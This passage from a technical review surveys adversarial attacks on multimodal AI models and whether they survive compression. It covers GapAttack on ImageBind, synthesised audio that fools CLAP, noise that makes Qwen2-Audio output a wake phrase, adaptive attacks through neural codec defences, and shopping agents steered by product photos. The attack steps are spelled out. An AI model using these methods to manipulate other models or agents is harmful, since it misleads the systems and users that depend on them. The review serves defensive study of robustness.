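*GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, 2026) tests attacks at 32 levels on ImageBind, an encoder that maps pictures, text and sound into one shared space, so that a picture of a dog and the word "dog" are near each other. The attacks moved the embeddings of 100 pictures (their positions in this space) towards a randomly chosen text label. A separate captioning program then described each picture from its embedding. An attack counted as a success if the target label was among the ten, out of 1,000, that best matched the caption.

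They compared two versions. One only brings the picture's embedding closer to the target text. The other, GapAttack, also keeps it on the side of the space where pictures normally lie. The table averages the success rates over five degrees of closeness to the target:

| Attack | No channel | JPEG, quality 75 | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness only | 39.4% | 23.4% | 59% |
| GapAttack | 45.4% | 23.2% | 51% |

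Both kept more than half of their success at a quality that eliminated the success of Seip and Hein's attack. But the improvement on untouched files disappeared after compression, as it had with Li and colleagues' picture. GapAttack did reach a higher peak after JPEG, 35% against 31%, but only when stopped at the right degree of closeness.

Sawai and Zhou also measured how far each transformation moved the embeddings of attacked pictures. On a scale where 1 means no movement, pictures attacked with GapAttack scored 0.50 after JPEG, 0.44 after a left-right flip and 0.30 after blur, while unattacked pictures scored 0.93, 0.97 and 0.91. The flip deletes nothing, so these perturbations must also depend on where their patterns are in the picture. The same was probably true of the perturbations that Yao and colleagues mirrored.

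The two tests differ in almost everything, including perturbation size, so perturbation size alone may not explain the difference between 3% and over 50%. One test requires an agent to choose one product from five, while the other only requires a caption to bring its target into the top 1% of the labels.

Li and colleagues' result also goes against the size explanation. Their attack collapsed at quality 90, which should leave nearly all the brightness patterns in place at their usual limits of 16 and 32 levels. They do not state the limit used for their transformation table.

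The way JPEG handles colour may be part of the reason. At ordinary settings, most JPEG software halves the resolution of the two colour channels in each direction, which removes three-quarters of the patterns in each channel, or half of all the patterns in the picture. It does this at both quality 90 and quality 50, which would explain why Li and colleagues found no difference between them.

Seip and Hein's figures hint at the same thing. Rounding alone at quality 90 should rarely change a pixel by close to 89 levels, but halving the colour resolution can do so at the border between two strong colours. Saving the attacked pictures at quality 90 with full colour resolution would test this. Colour can't fully explain what happened to Li and colleagues' picture, because a slight crop or a little darkening also ruined it. Kurakin and colleagues' idea that some perturbations rely on many finely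 balanced changes fits that result better.

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) varied size systematically in *RAID*, but for a different kind of transfer. RAID is a collection of 216,000 adversarial pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images. They optimised the pictures against seven detectors at once and tested them on nine others. They report the relative fall in AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a generated picture higher than a real one. The last column gives SSIM, which measures similarity to the original picture, with 1 for identical.

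| Pixel limit | Mean fall in AUROC | Range over nine detectors | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 23% | 9% to 63% | 0.85 |
| 16 levels | 31% | 13% to 81% | 0.63 |
| 32 levels | 41% | 18% to 88% | 0.47 |

Larger perturbations transferred better across models but reduced quality considerably. Some of the smaller drops in AUROC may be due to degradation alone, since random noise with the same pixel limits lowered AUROC by 10% to 16% on the seven original detectors.

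Eddoubi and colleagues deliberately stored the pictures as lossless PNGs, so the figures don't measure survival under lossy compression. The only transformation in this comparison was the rounding of pixel values to whole levels for the PNG file, which changed the results by at most half a percentage point.

Grebe and colleagues' tests under JPEG give better evidence on size. Doubling the limit from 8 to 16 levels barely helped perturbations trained without JPEG but greatly helped those trained with it. Size seems to help most when the optimiser has already put the perturbation where the channel preserves it.

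A larger limit can also raise success after a channel simply because it raises success everywhere. With no transformation, Li and colleagues' average success on another model, LLaVA-1.5, rose unevenly from 57% at a limit of 4 levels to 82% at 32. Without the corresponding figures after JPEG, it is unclear whether retention rose too.

### Sounds made from scratch

An attacker can generate a new recording instead of altering an existing file. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) compared newly generated recordings with ordinary bounded perturbations, and included no channel in the optimisation of either. They attacked CLAP (Contrastive Language–Audio Pretraining) models, which place sounds and written descriptions in a shared space, much as ImageBind does. Other developers build these encoders into systems that classify, search and caption sounds.

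The bounded attack changes each sample by at most 0.0025, which puts the perturbation about 28 to 32 dB below the recording. The synthesis attack works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a sound generator, Stable Audio Open, on one class of sound, such as gunshots.
2. Generate new examples. At each step of the generation, nudge the sound towards whatever four public CLAP models would label as the target class, such as hammering.
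3. Discard any example that neither of two independent audio models recognises as the original class with at least 90% confidence.
4. From the ten candidates made for each pair of classes, keep the one that misleads the CLAP models most.

Torp and colleagues then applied four kinds of processing: MP3 compression down to 32 kbps, resampling down to 8,000 samples a second and back, low-pass filtering, and white noise. They tested LAION-CLAP, one of the four models they had attacked, so the target model stayed the same. The strongest low-pass filter kept only the lowest eighth of the frequency range, which is everything below about 2.8 kHz at the usual 44,100 samples a second.

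In all four tests the synthesised sounds lost success more slowly than the bounded perturbations as the processing grew stronger. They kept a substantial success rate even at the strongest settings, including MP3 at 32 kbps. For resampling, the figures allow a calculation of retention on two collections of everyday sounds:

| Collection | Attack | No channel | After 8 kHz resampling | Retention |
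|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | Synthesised | 86.4% | about 74% | 86% |
| ESC-50 | Bounded | 89.8% | below 74% | below 82% |
| UrbanSound8K | Synthesised | 78.9% | about 74% | 94% |
| UrbanSound8K | Bounded | 83.9% | below 74% | below 88% |

On both collections, the bounded attack had the higher success rate before resampling and the lower one afterwards, so its retention must have been lower. The UrbanSound8K percentages are consistent with only 90 synthesised sounds, one for each ordered pair of the ten classes. If so, a retention of 94% means that about 67 sounds worked after resampling, down from 71.

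Resampling to 8,000 samples a second removes everything above 4 kHz, so whatever misled the model in those sounds lay below that. Roh and colleagues found most of their perturbation's energy in the same range, but the attacks here were not trained on a codec.

Chance does not explain the success rates. When the same generator ran without the nudging, LAION-CLAP classified its sounds as the target class 0.6% of the time for ESC-50 and 3.3% of the time for UrbanSound8K.

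The survival at 32 kbps is striking because Roh and colleagues' attack on speech, which was trained through Opus, still fell to 8% after MP3 at that bitrate. But Roh and colleagues needed a whole sentence word for word, which is a very different task from getting a model to choose one label from a list of ten or fifty, as Torp and colleagues did.

### Content or size?

A natural explanation is that the synthesised sounds carry their misleading features in their content. Codec designers try to preserve whatever people use to recognise a sound. A bounded perturbation is a faint layer on top of the recording, so a codec can discard it and leave the recording almost unchanged. In a synthesised gunshot, the features that make CLAP identify it as hammering are part of the gunshot itself, so a codec that discarded them would fail to preserve the sound.

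The synthesis attack can also make changes of any size, because there is no original recording it has to stay close to. In the noise test, the strongest white noise was 20 dB below the recording, which gave it roughly 6 to 14 times the power of the bounded perturbation but only a hundredth of the power of the synthesised sound. Based on power alone, we would expect the synthesised sounds to survive better, whatever they contained.

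Something similar probably applies to MP3 at 32 kbps, where the coding errors are likely to be louder than a perturbation 28 to 32 dB down. Torp and colleagues' playback test is consistent with this. They played the sounds through a loudspeaker, outdoors and in a parked car, and re-recorded them. A bounded perturbation with a larger limit remained strong on the CLAP models they had attacked.

Roh and colleagues' comparison of equally loud latent and waveform attacks comes closest to a test with perturbation size held constant. The latent perturbation, which a neural decoder had shaped to resemble natural sound, kept no larger share of its success than the waveform perturbation as the bitrate fell. That counts against the content explanation, although a decoded perturbation added to speech still differs considerably from a recording made entirely from scratch.

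It is also unclear how much of the original content the synthesised sounds keep. LAION-CLAP recognised 90% of the real ESC-50 recordings but only 62% of the generated ones before any nudging. Torp and colleagues ran no listening test, and their check required only one of two models to recognise a sound. Two of their published examples turn a gunshot into a hammer and a scream into a whistle, pairs that can sound alike to people too. If some of the sounds are ambiguous, their survival is unsurprising, because a listener might hear the target class both before and after compression.

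A third explanation is that the attack keeps the most misleading of ten sounds, which should favour sounds for which the model scores a wrong label far above the correct one. Chen and colleagues found that a large lead of this kind helped speaker-recognition attacks survive codecs. Torp and colleagues do not report the leads for either attack. They say they do not yet know why the synthesised sounds transfer better to other models, but suggest that a larger space of possible sounds contains more sounds that several models misread. The larger space could also produce large leads.

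A fair test would vary the bounded attack's limit and compare its results with those of the synthesised sounds at equal size and equal lead. A synthesised sound has no original recording to measure size against, but running the generator again from the same random starting point without the nudging gives a matching sound, and the difference between the two is the adversarial part. If the synthesised sounds still had higher retention, that would support the content explanation. At present, size alone can explain the order of the results.

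Seip and Hein also printed "Choose this product" across the photograph, a much cruder change of content that needs no access to the model. With the same prompt as in the earlier table, the agents picked that product 36.6% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the invisible perturbation. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut the invisible perturbation's rate to 22.6%. It would normally leave large printed words legible, but Seip and Hein did not compress the printed version. If compression has little effect on it, as expected, a seller whose photographs go through JPEG would be picked more often with the printed words, though any shopper could see them.

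## Neural codecs as the unseen channel

A neural codec rebuilds a sound from a limited set of learned codes, so it can lose even a loud perturbation if no combination of codes reproduces it. At moderate settings, MP3 and JPEG roughly preserve the original waveform or picture, whereas a neural codec may return a waveform that sounds the same but differs in details that many perturbations depend on.

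### An attack that EnCodec mostly stopped

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, attacked Qwen2-Audio with four seconds of noise with no speech or music underneath. They optimised the audio samples directly until the model replied "Hey Qwen", the phrase that would wake an imagined voice assistant. They meant to play the noise through a loudspeaker, so at each step they shifted it in time, added random noise and blanked out random frequency bands. They deliberately left EnCodec out of the optimisation, which makes it a held-out channel.

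They then tested the original file and an iPhone recording of it playing from a laptop:

| EnCodec bitrate | Original file | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| No codec | 100% | 100% |
| 24 kbps | 50% | 0% |
| 12 kbps | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 to 6 kbps | 0% | 0% |

Each rate comes from ten replies to the same sound, so the 50% rate represents five replies, and the whole table covers only one perturbation. Still, the contrast with other processing is large. The original file kept a 70% success rate after full-strength noise reduction and a 100% rate after its sampling rate was changed by 20%. The perturbation also survived being played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone in a room, so its robustness to playback did not carry over to a neural codec.

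Masking cannot explain the failure, because there was no louder carrier to hide the noise. EnCodec could use all its codes for the perturbation and still did not reproduce it well enough. Perhaps its codes, learned from ordinary recordings, fit speech and music much better than they fit optimised noise.

Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew about EnCodec could probably get past it. They had seen this with time shifts, which defeated noise only if it had been optimised without them.

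### How many codebooks should a defender use?

Each codebook EnCodec uses adds 0.75 kbps to its bitrate, so 12 kbps means 16 codebooks and 24 kbps means 32. Prescott and colleagues studied the number of codebooks, or quantisation depth, as a defence for two speech recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. They put EnCodec, DAC or Mimi in front of each recogniser and varied the depth from 2 to 32. The untargeted attacks were meant only to raise the word error rate, which can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.

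In the first version of *Trade-offs Between Capacity and Robustness in Neural Audio Codecs* (2026), attacks designed without accounting for the codec did the least harm when it used an intermediate number of codebooks, typically four to eight. With only two codebooks, the codec preserves little of a faint perturbation, but it also damages the speech enough to cause errors on clean recordings. With 32, it reproduces the sound finely enough to include much of the perturbation.

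Prescott and colleagues also counted how many codes changed when they attacked a recording. The share that changed rose with depth, and its rank correlation with the extra transcription errors was above 0.7 for every pairing of codec and recogniser. But errors stayed low until about 80% to 90% of the codes had changed. Later codebooks encode such small remainders that almost any disturbance can alter their codes. The paper's first version does not compare the attacks with random noise of the same size, so the count may reflect how much the sound changed more than how harmful the change was.

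The next table gives word error rates for attacks that could change each sample by at most 0.01. The PGD attack did not use the codec, so its columns measure transfer to a held-out channel. The BPDA attack was adaptive, using the straight-through estimator and averaging over slightly noisy copies of the recording. The neural codecs ran at about 4.5 kbps.

| Codec | Whisper, PGD | Whisper, BPDA | wav2vec 2.0, PGD | wav2vec 2.0, BPDA |
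|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | | 23.2% | |
| MP3 | 29.5% | 104.7% | 23.3% | 24.2% |
| Opus | 40.5% | 32.6% | 38.8% | 29.9% |
| EnCodec | 39.0% | 11.2% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| DAC | 26.9% | 8.7% | 10.8% | 7.8% |
| Mimi | 32.1% | 10.8% | 10.2% | 7.8% |

All three neural codecs weakened the PGD attack on Whisper, but none removed it. With a limit of 0.005, the BPDA attack left Whisper's error rate at about 7% through each codec, so the codecs alone probably cause no more errors than that. If so, the PGD perturbation caused roughly 20 to 32 percentage points of the error rate that remained after the codecs.

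The first version's figures do not quite support its conclusion that neural codecs beat MP3 and Opus for both recognisers. Under PGD, Whisper made fewer errors after MP3 than after EnCodec or Mimi. The comparison was also supposed to match bitrates, with MP3 at 4.5 kbps, but the later version lists the same MP3 results at 8 kbps.

### Why the best depth changed

The first version also concluded that middle depths kept their advantage under adaptive attack. The later version, *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, withdraws that conclusion and says that the best depth depends on the attack.

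The table already gives a reason for doubt, because the attack was weaker when it accounted for a neural codec. This is a sign of poor optimisation, as in the earlier speaker-recognition tests. The same sign was there in the first version, where BPDA with a limit of 0.02 caused fewer errors on Whisper through every neural codec than PGD did with half that limit. Prescott and colleagues justified their settings by reporting that the error rate changed by less than 2% when they tried up to 500 optimisation steps, but extra steps do not help when the gradient points the wrong way.

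They tracked the loss while optimising the later version and found that BPDA had barely moved it. The straight-through estimator is poorly suited to neural codecs because their output can differ considerably from their input. Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026) measured EnCodec's error on clean speech with its quantiser switched off in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*. The error had about an eighth of the speech's power, which is probably more than the perturbations here had.

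Prescott and colleagues therefore added an attack called SoftVQ-PGD, which uses a smooth approximation of the quantiser. The usual way to build one is to replace the choice of the nearest codebook entry with a weighted average of all entries:

$$\tilde q(z) = \sum_k w_k c_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-\|z-c_k\|^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\|z-c_j\|^2/\tau}}$$

Here $z$ is the list of numbers to quantise, $c_k$ is entry $k$ of the codebook, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the average is weighted towards the nearest entries. A small change in $z$ now changes the output slightly, so the attacker can use the gradient to estimate which codes are easy to shift and what shifting them would do.

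With a limit of 0.005, this attack caused many more errors than PGD or BPDA at shallow and middle depths, and the dip in errors at middle depths largely disappeared. Adding codebooks usually lowered the error rate or left it about the same, with exceptions such as DAC in front of Whisper. Four to eight codebooks may still be a good choice against an attacker who ignores the codec, but not against one who optimises through its quantiser.

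Rounding may explain why a shallow codec would be weak against such an attacker. With few codebooks, neighbouring codes represent quite different sounds, so a small push across the boundary between them changes the output a lot. In a deeper codec, later codebooks correct the remaining error and bring the rebuilt sound closer to the input. SoftVQ-PGD can aim for the boundaries, which an attacker who can't see them would cross only by luck.

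### Latent-Mark, a watermark that has to survive

A watermark is a hidden signal that lets the owner of a recording recognise it later. Unlike an attack, it does not make any model misread anything, but its designer faces a similar problem because a faint change to the waveform has to survive codecs the designer did not choose.

Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *LATENT-MARK*, optimise the waveform so that a codec's latent representation shifts in a secret direction $v$. The detector re-encodes a suspect recording and averages the shift over all $L$ frames:

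$$\bar p(s) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\langle z_t, v\rangle$$

where $z_t$ is the latent representation of frame $t$. The detector reports a watermark if this average exceeds a threshold. Averaging makes the task easier than most attacks, since errors in individual frames tend to cancel, whereas one wrong word can ruin a target sentence.

After compression by SNAC, the neural codec used in the optimisation, the detector still found 58% to 93% of the watermarks, depending on the dataset. For three earlier watermarking methods, the detection rate was between 0% and 8%.

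Chen, Lai and colleagues then tried the codecs SNAC (44 kHz), EnCodec (48 kHz) and DAC (24 kHz). The table averages their results over five collections. The first three rows differ only in how the researchers chose $v$: from the line between two clusters of codebook entries, from the direction in which the entries vary most, or at random. The other rows use several codecs together.

| Optimised on | SNAC 44 | EnCodec 48 | DAC 24 |
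|---|---|---|---|
| SNAC 24, cluster direction | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| SNAC 24, most varied direction | 78.2% | 67.8% | 85.6% |
| SNAC 24, random direction | 62.2% | 41.4% | 73.1% |
| SNAC 32, DAC 16, DAC 44 | 94.1% | 96.5% | 90.3% |
| SNAC 32, EnCodec 24, EnCodec 32 | 96.0% | 99.7% | 86.8% |
| SNAC 24, DAC 24, EnCodec 24 | 90.2% | 97.5% | 82.4% |
| SNAC 24, DAC 44, FunCodec | 60.5% | 64.4% | 67.0% |
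| SNAC 24, FunCodec, APCodec | 60.8% | 65.8% | 59.4% |

These percentages include only watermarks that had already survived SNAC at 24 kHz, so the overall survival rate is lower. One of the results is also not held out, because the set with three 24 kHz codecs includes the same DAC used in the test.

Chen, Lai and colleagues argue that a watermark transfers best when the optimisation included a codec similar in design to the test codec. SNAC, EnCodec and DAC are similar in that each quantises in stages, with each stage encoding the remainder left by the one before. The two sets with FunCodec scored about 30 points lower than the other mixed sets, which fits this explanation. But both of those sets also contained SNAC, and they still scored poorly on SNAC at another sampling rate. The first mixed set contained two versions of DAC and no EnCodec, yet it did better on EnCodec than on DAC. The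 set that included the test version of DAC had its lowest score on that version.

The paper also reports that optimising on several codecs consistently beats optimising on one, provided one of them is related to the unseen codec. In its table, however, SNAC alone with the cluster direction beats every mixed set on average. The mixed versions used a different detector, which takes the median score across their training codecs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding codecs.

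The choice of direction seems to matter more. In these five collections, the cluster direction survived the training codec 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the random direction. On the unseen codecs, the gap was 26 to 58 percentage points. Part of that gap comes from one music collection where the random direction almost always failed, but a clear gap remains without that collection.

### Testing directions at equal size

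Brulec and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of direction with their own watermark, DeltaMark, which perturbs EnCodec's latent representation as Roh and colleagues' attack does. The perturbation encodes a 16-bit message and is the same for every recording that carries that message.

They passed each watermarked sound through EnCodec again and measured how much of the original perturbation came back. If $d$ is the perturbation they added and $d'$ the one they recovered, the measure is

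$$\frac{\langle d', d\rangle}{\|d\|^2}$$

which is 1 for complete preservation and 0 if nothing remains in the original direction. They repeated this with random perturbations of equal size, and with the learned perturbations shuffled either across time or across the 128 latent dimensions.

| Perturbation | EnCodec, 24 kbps | EnCodec, 6 kbps |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.458 | 0.375 |
| Shuffled across time | 0.416 | 0.323 |
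| Shuffled across dimensions | 0.246 | 0.174 |
| Random | 0.242 | 0.158 |

The learned perturbations survived about twice as well as random ones, and nearly all of the advantage came from which latent dimensions they changed. Their size in the latent space cannot explain the advantage, but their loudness might. Brulec and colleagues did not match the controls for loudness, and the decoder could turn changes in some dimensions into louder sound than equal changes in others.

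They also trained one version of DeltaMark through EnCodec and another with only ordinary distortions such as noise and filtering. After EnCodec at 6 kbps, the detector found 92.5% of the first version's watermarks and 90.5% of the second's. The rates of full message recovery differed much more, at 37.0% and 13.1%. An attack that needs a particular sentence word for word is closer to full message recovery than to detection, so high watermark detection rates are weak evidence that such an attack would survive.

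EnCodec was not truly unseen even for the second version, because EnCodec's own encoder and decoder produced the watermark. DAC was unseen, and the detector found 96.5% to 99.5% of the codec-trained watermarks after audio passed through it. After TiCodec, another unseen neural codec, the detector found 6.9%. Surviving one unseen neural codec therefore does not guarantee surviving another. *NeuMark* (2026), which describes a watermark built in another codec's latent space, reports the most trouble with WavTokenizer-style compression, where a single quantiser must represent all the speech and leaves little room for anything else.

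Conventional codecs did much less damage to DeltaMark's watermarks. The detector found every watermark after MP3 at 32 kbps and after AAC at 64 kbps, although AAC had destroyed nearly all of Roh and colleagues' attacks on English speech for two models. AAC evidently doesn't erase everything that EnCodec's decoder produces. DeltaMark's detector averages over time, so a short delay should hardly affect it. Its success is therefore compatible with a delay having caused some of the attacks' failures after AAC, but detecting a watermark is also an easier task.

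### JPEG AI and transfer between bitrates

Research on learned image codecs goes back slightly further. In *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI*, Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues (2024) studied JPEG AI, the first international standard for compressing images entirely with neural networks. They perturbed images so that they came out badly after decompression. Because the target was the codec itself, with no classifier behind it, a perturbation that also works on another codec has transferred across models rather than across channels.

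One study compared three versions of JPEG AI at four bitrates each. Perturbations made for one bitrate also damaged pictures at others, and they transferred better from low bitrates to high ones than the reverse. They also transferred between versions, so an attacker might use an old release to prepare an attack on a new one.

The follow-up study, *NIC-RobustBench* (Bychkov, Abud and colleagues, 2025), covered ten learned codecs and again found strong transfer between bitrates of the same codec. Within a family, the models that compressed most heavily were the hardest to attack. Bychkov and colleagues suggest that these models act like low-pass filters. If so, transfer probably works better from low bitrates to high ones for the same reason that Yao and colleagues' blur-trained perturbations survived noise, while noise-trained ones did not survive blur.

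### Learned image codecs in front of a classifier

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) used learned codecs as channels in the ordinary sense, by placing each one in front of an image classifier. The table gives ResNet50's accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 levels out of 255. The middle column shows attacks that ignored the codec, and the last column shows the most damaging of the paper's adaptive attacks.

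| Codec | No attack | Codec ignored | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 1.0% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 58.8% | 16.4% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 34.5% |

Perturbations made without the codec almost never survived ELIC, HiFiC or CRDR. Hyperprior, which harmed accuracy on clean pictures least, let the most through. The codecs that stopped these attacks best also caused many errors of their own.

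No single way of computing gradients worked best for every codec. Attacking Hyperprior with its true gradient left accuracy at 78.8%, which looks like near-perfect robustness, but random noise worked no worse than that gradient. The straight-through estimator cut accuracy to 10.9%, and a second network trained to imitate the codec cut it to 1.0%. For ELIC, the true gradient worked best, and the straight-through estimator left accuracy at 40.0%. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reported promising results from compressing a picture several times. Räber and colleagues found that much of this protection disappeared when they computed the attack through fewer rounds of compression.

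They credit the remaining robustness to realism. A codec trained for realism replaces the detail it discarded with plausible new detail, such as invented leaf texture. CRDR's realism is adjustable, and under the best adaptive attack the more realistic version kept 56% of its clean accuracy, compared with 35% for the less realistic one. The advantage persisted when they increased the attack from 10 steps to 400, but accuracy with high realism fell to 19.2%, and to 6.5% when they also doubled the limit on how much each pixel could change.

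Bychkov and colleagues, by contrast, rank generative codecs such as HiFiC among the most vulnerable. The two results are compatible because they measure different kinds of damage. If a perturbation makes a codec reconstruct a tree with different leaves, the picture has changed considerably, but a classifier can still recognise the tree.
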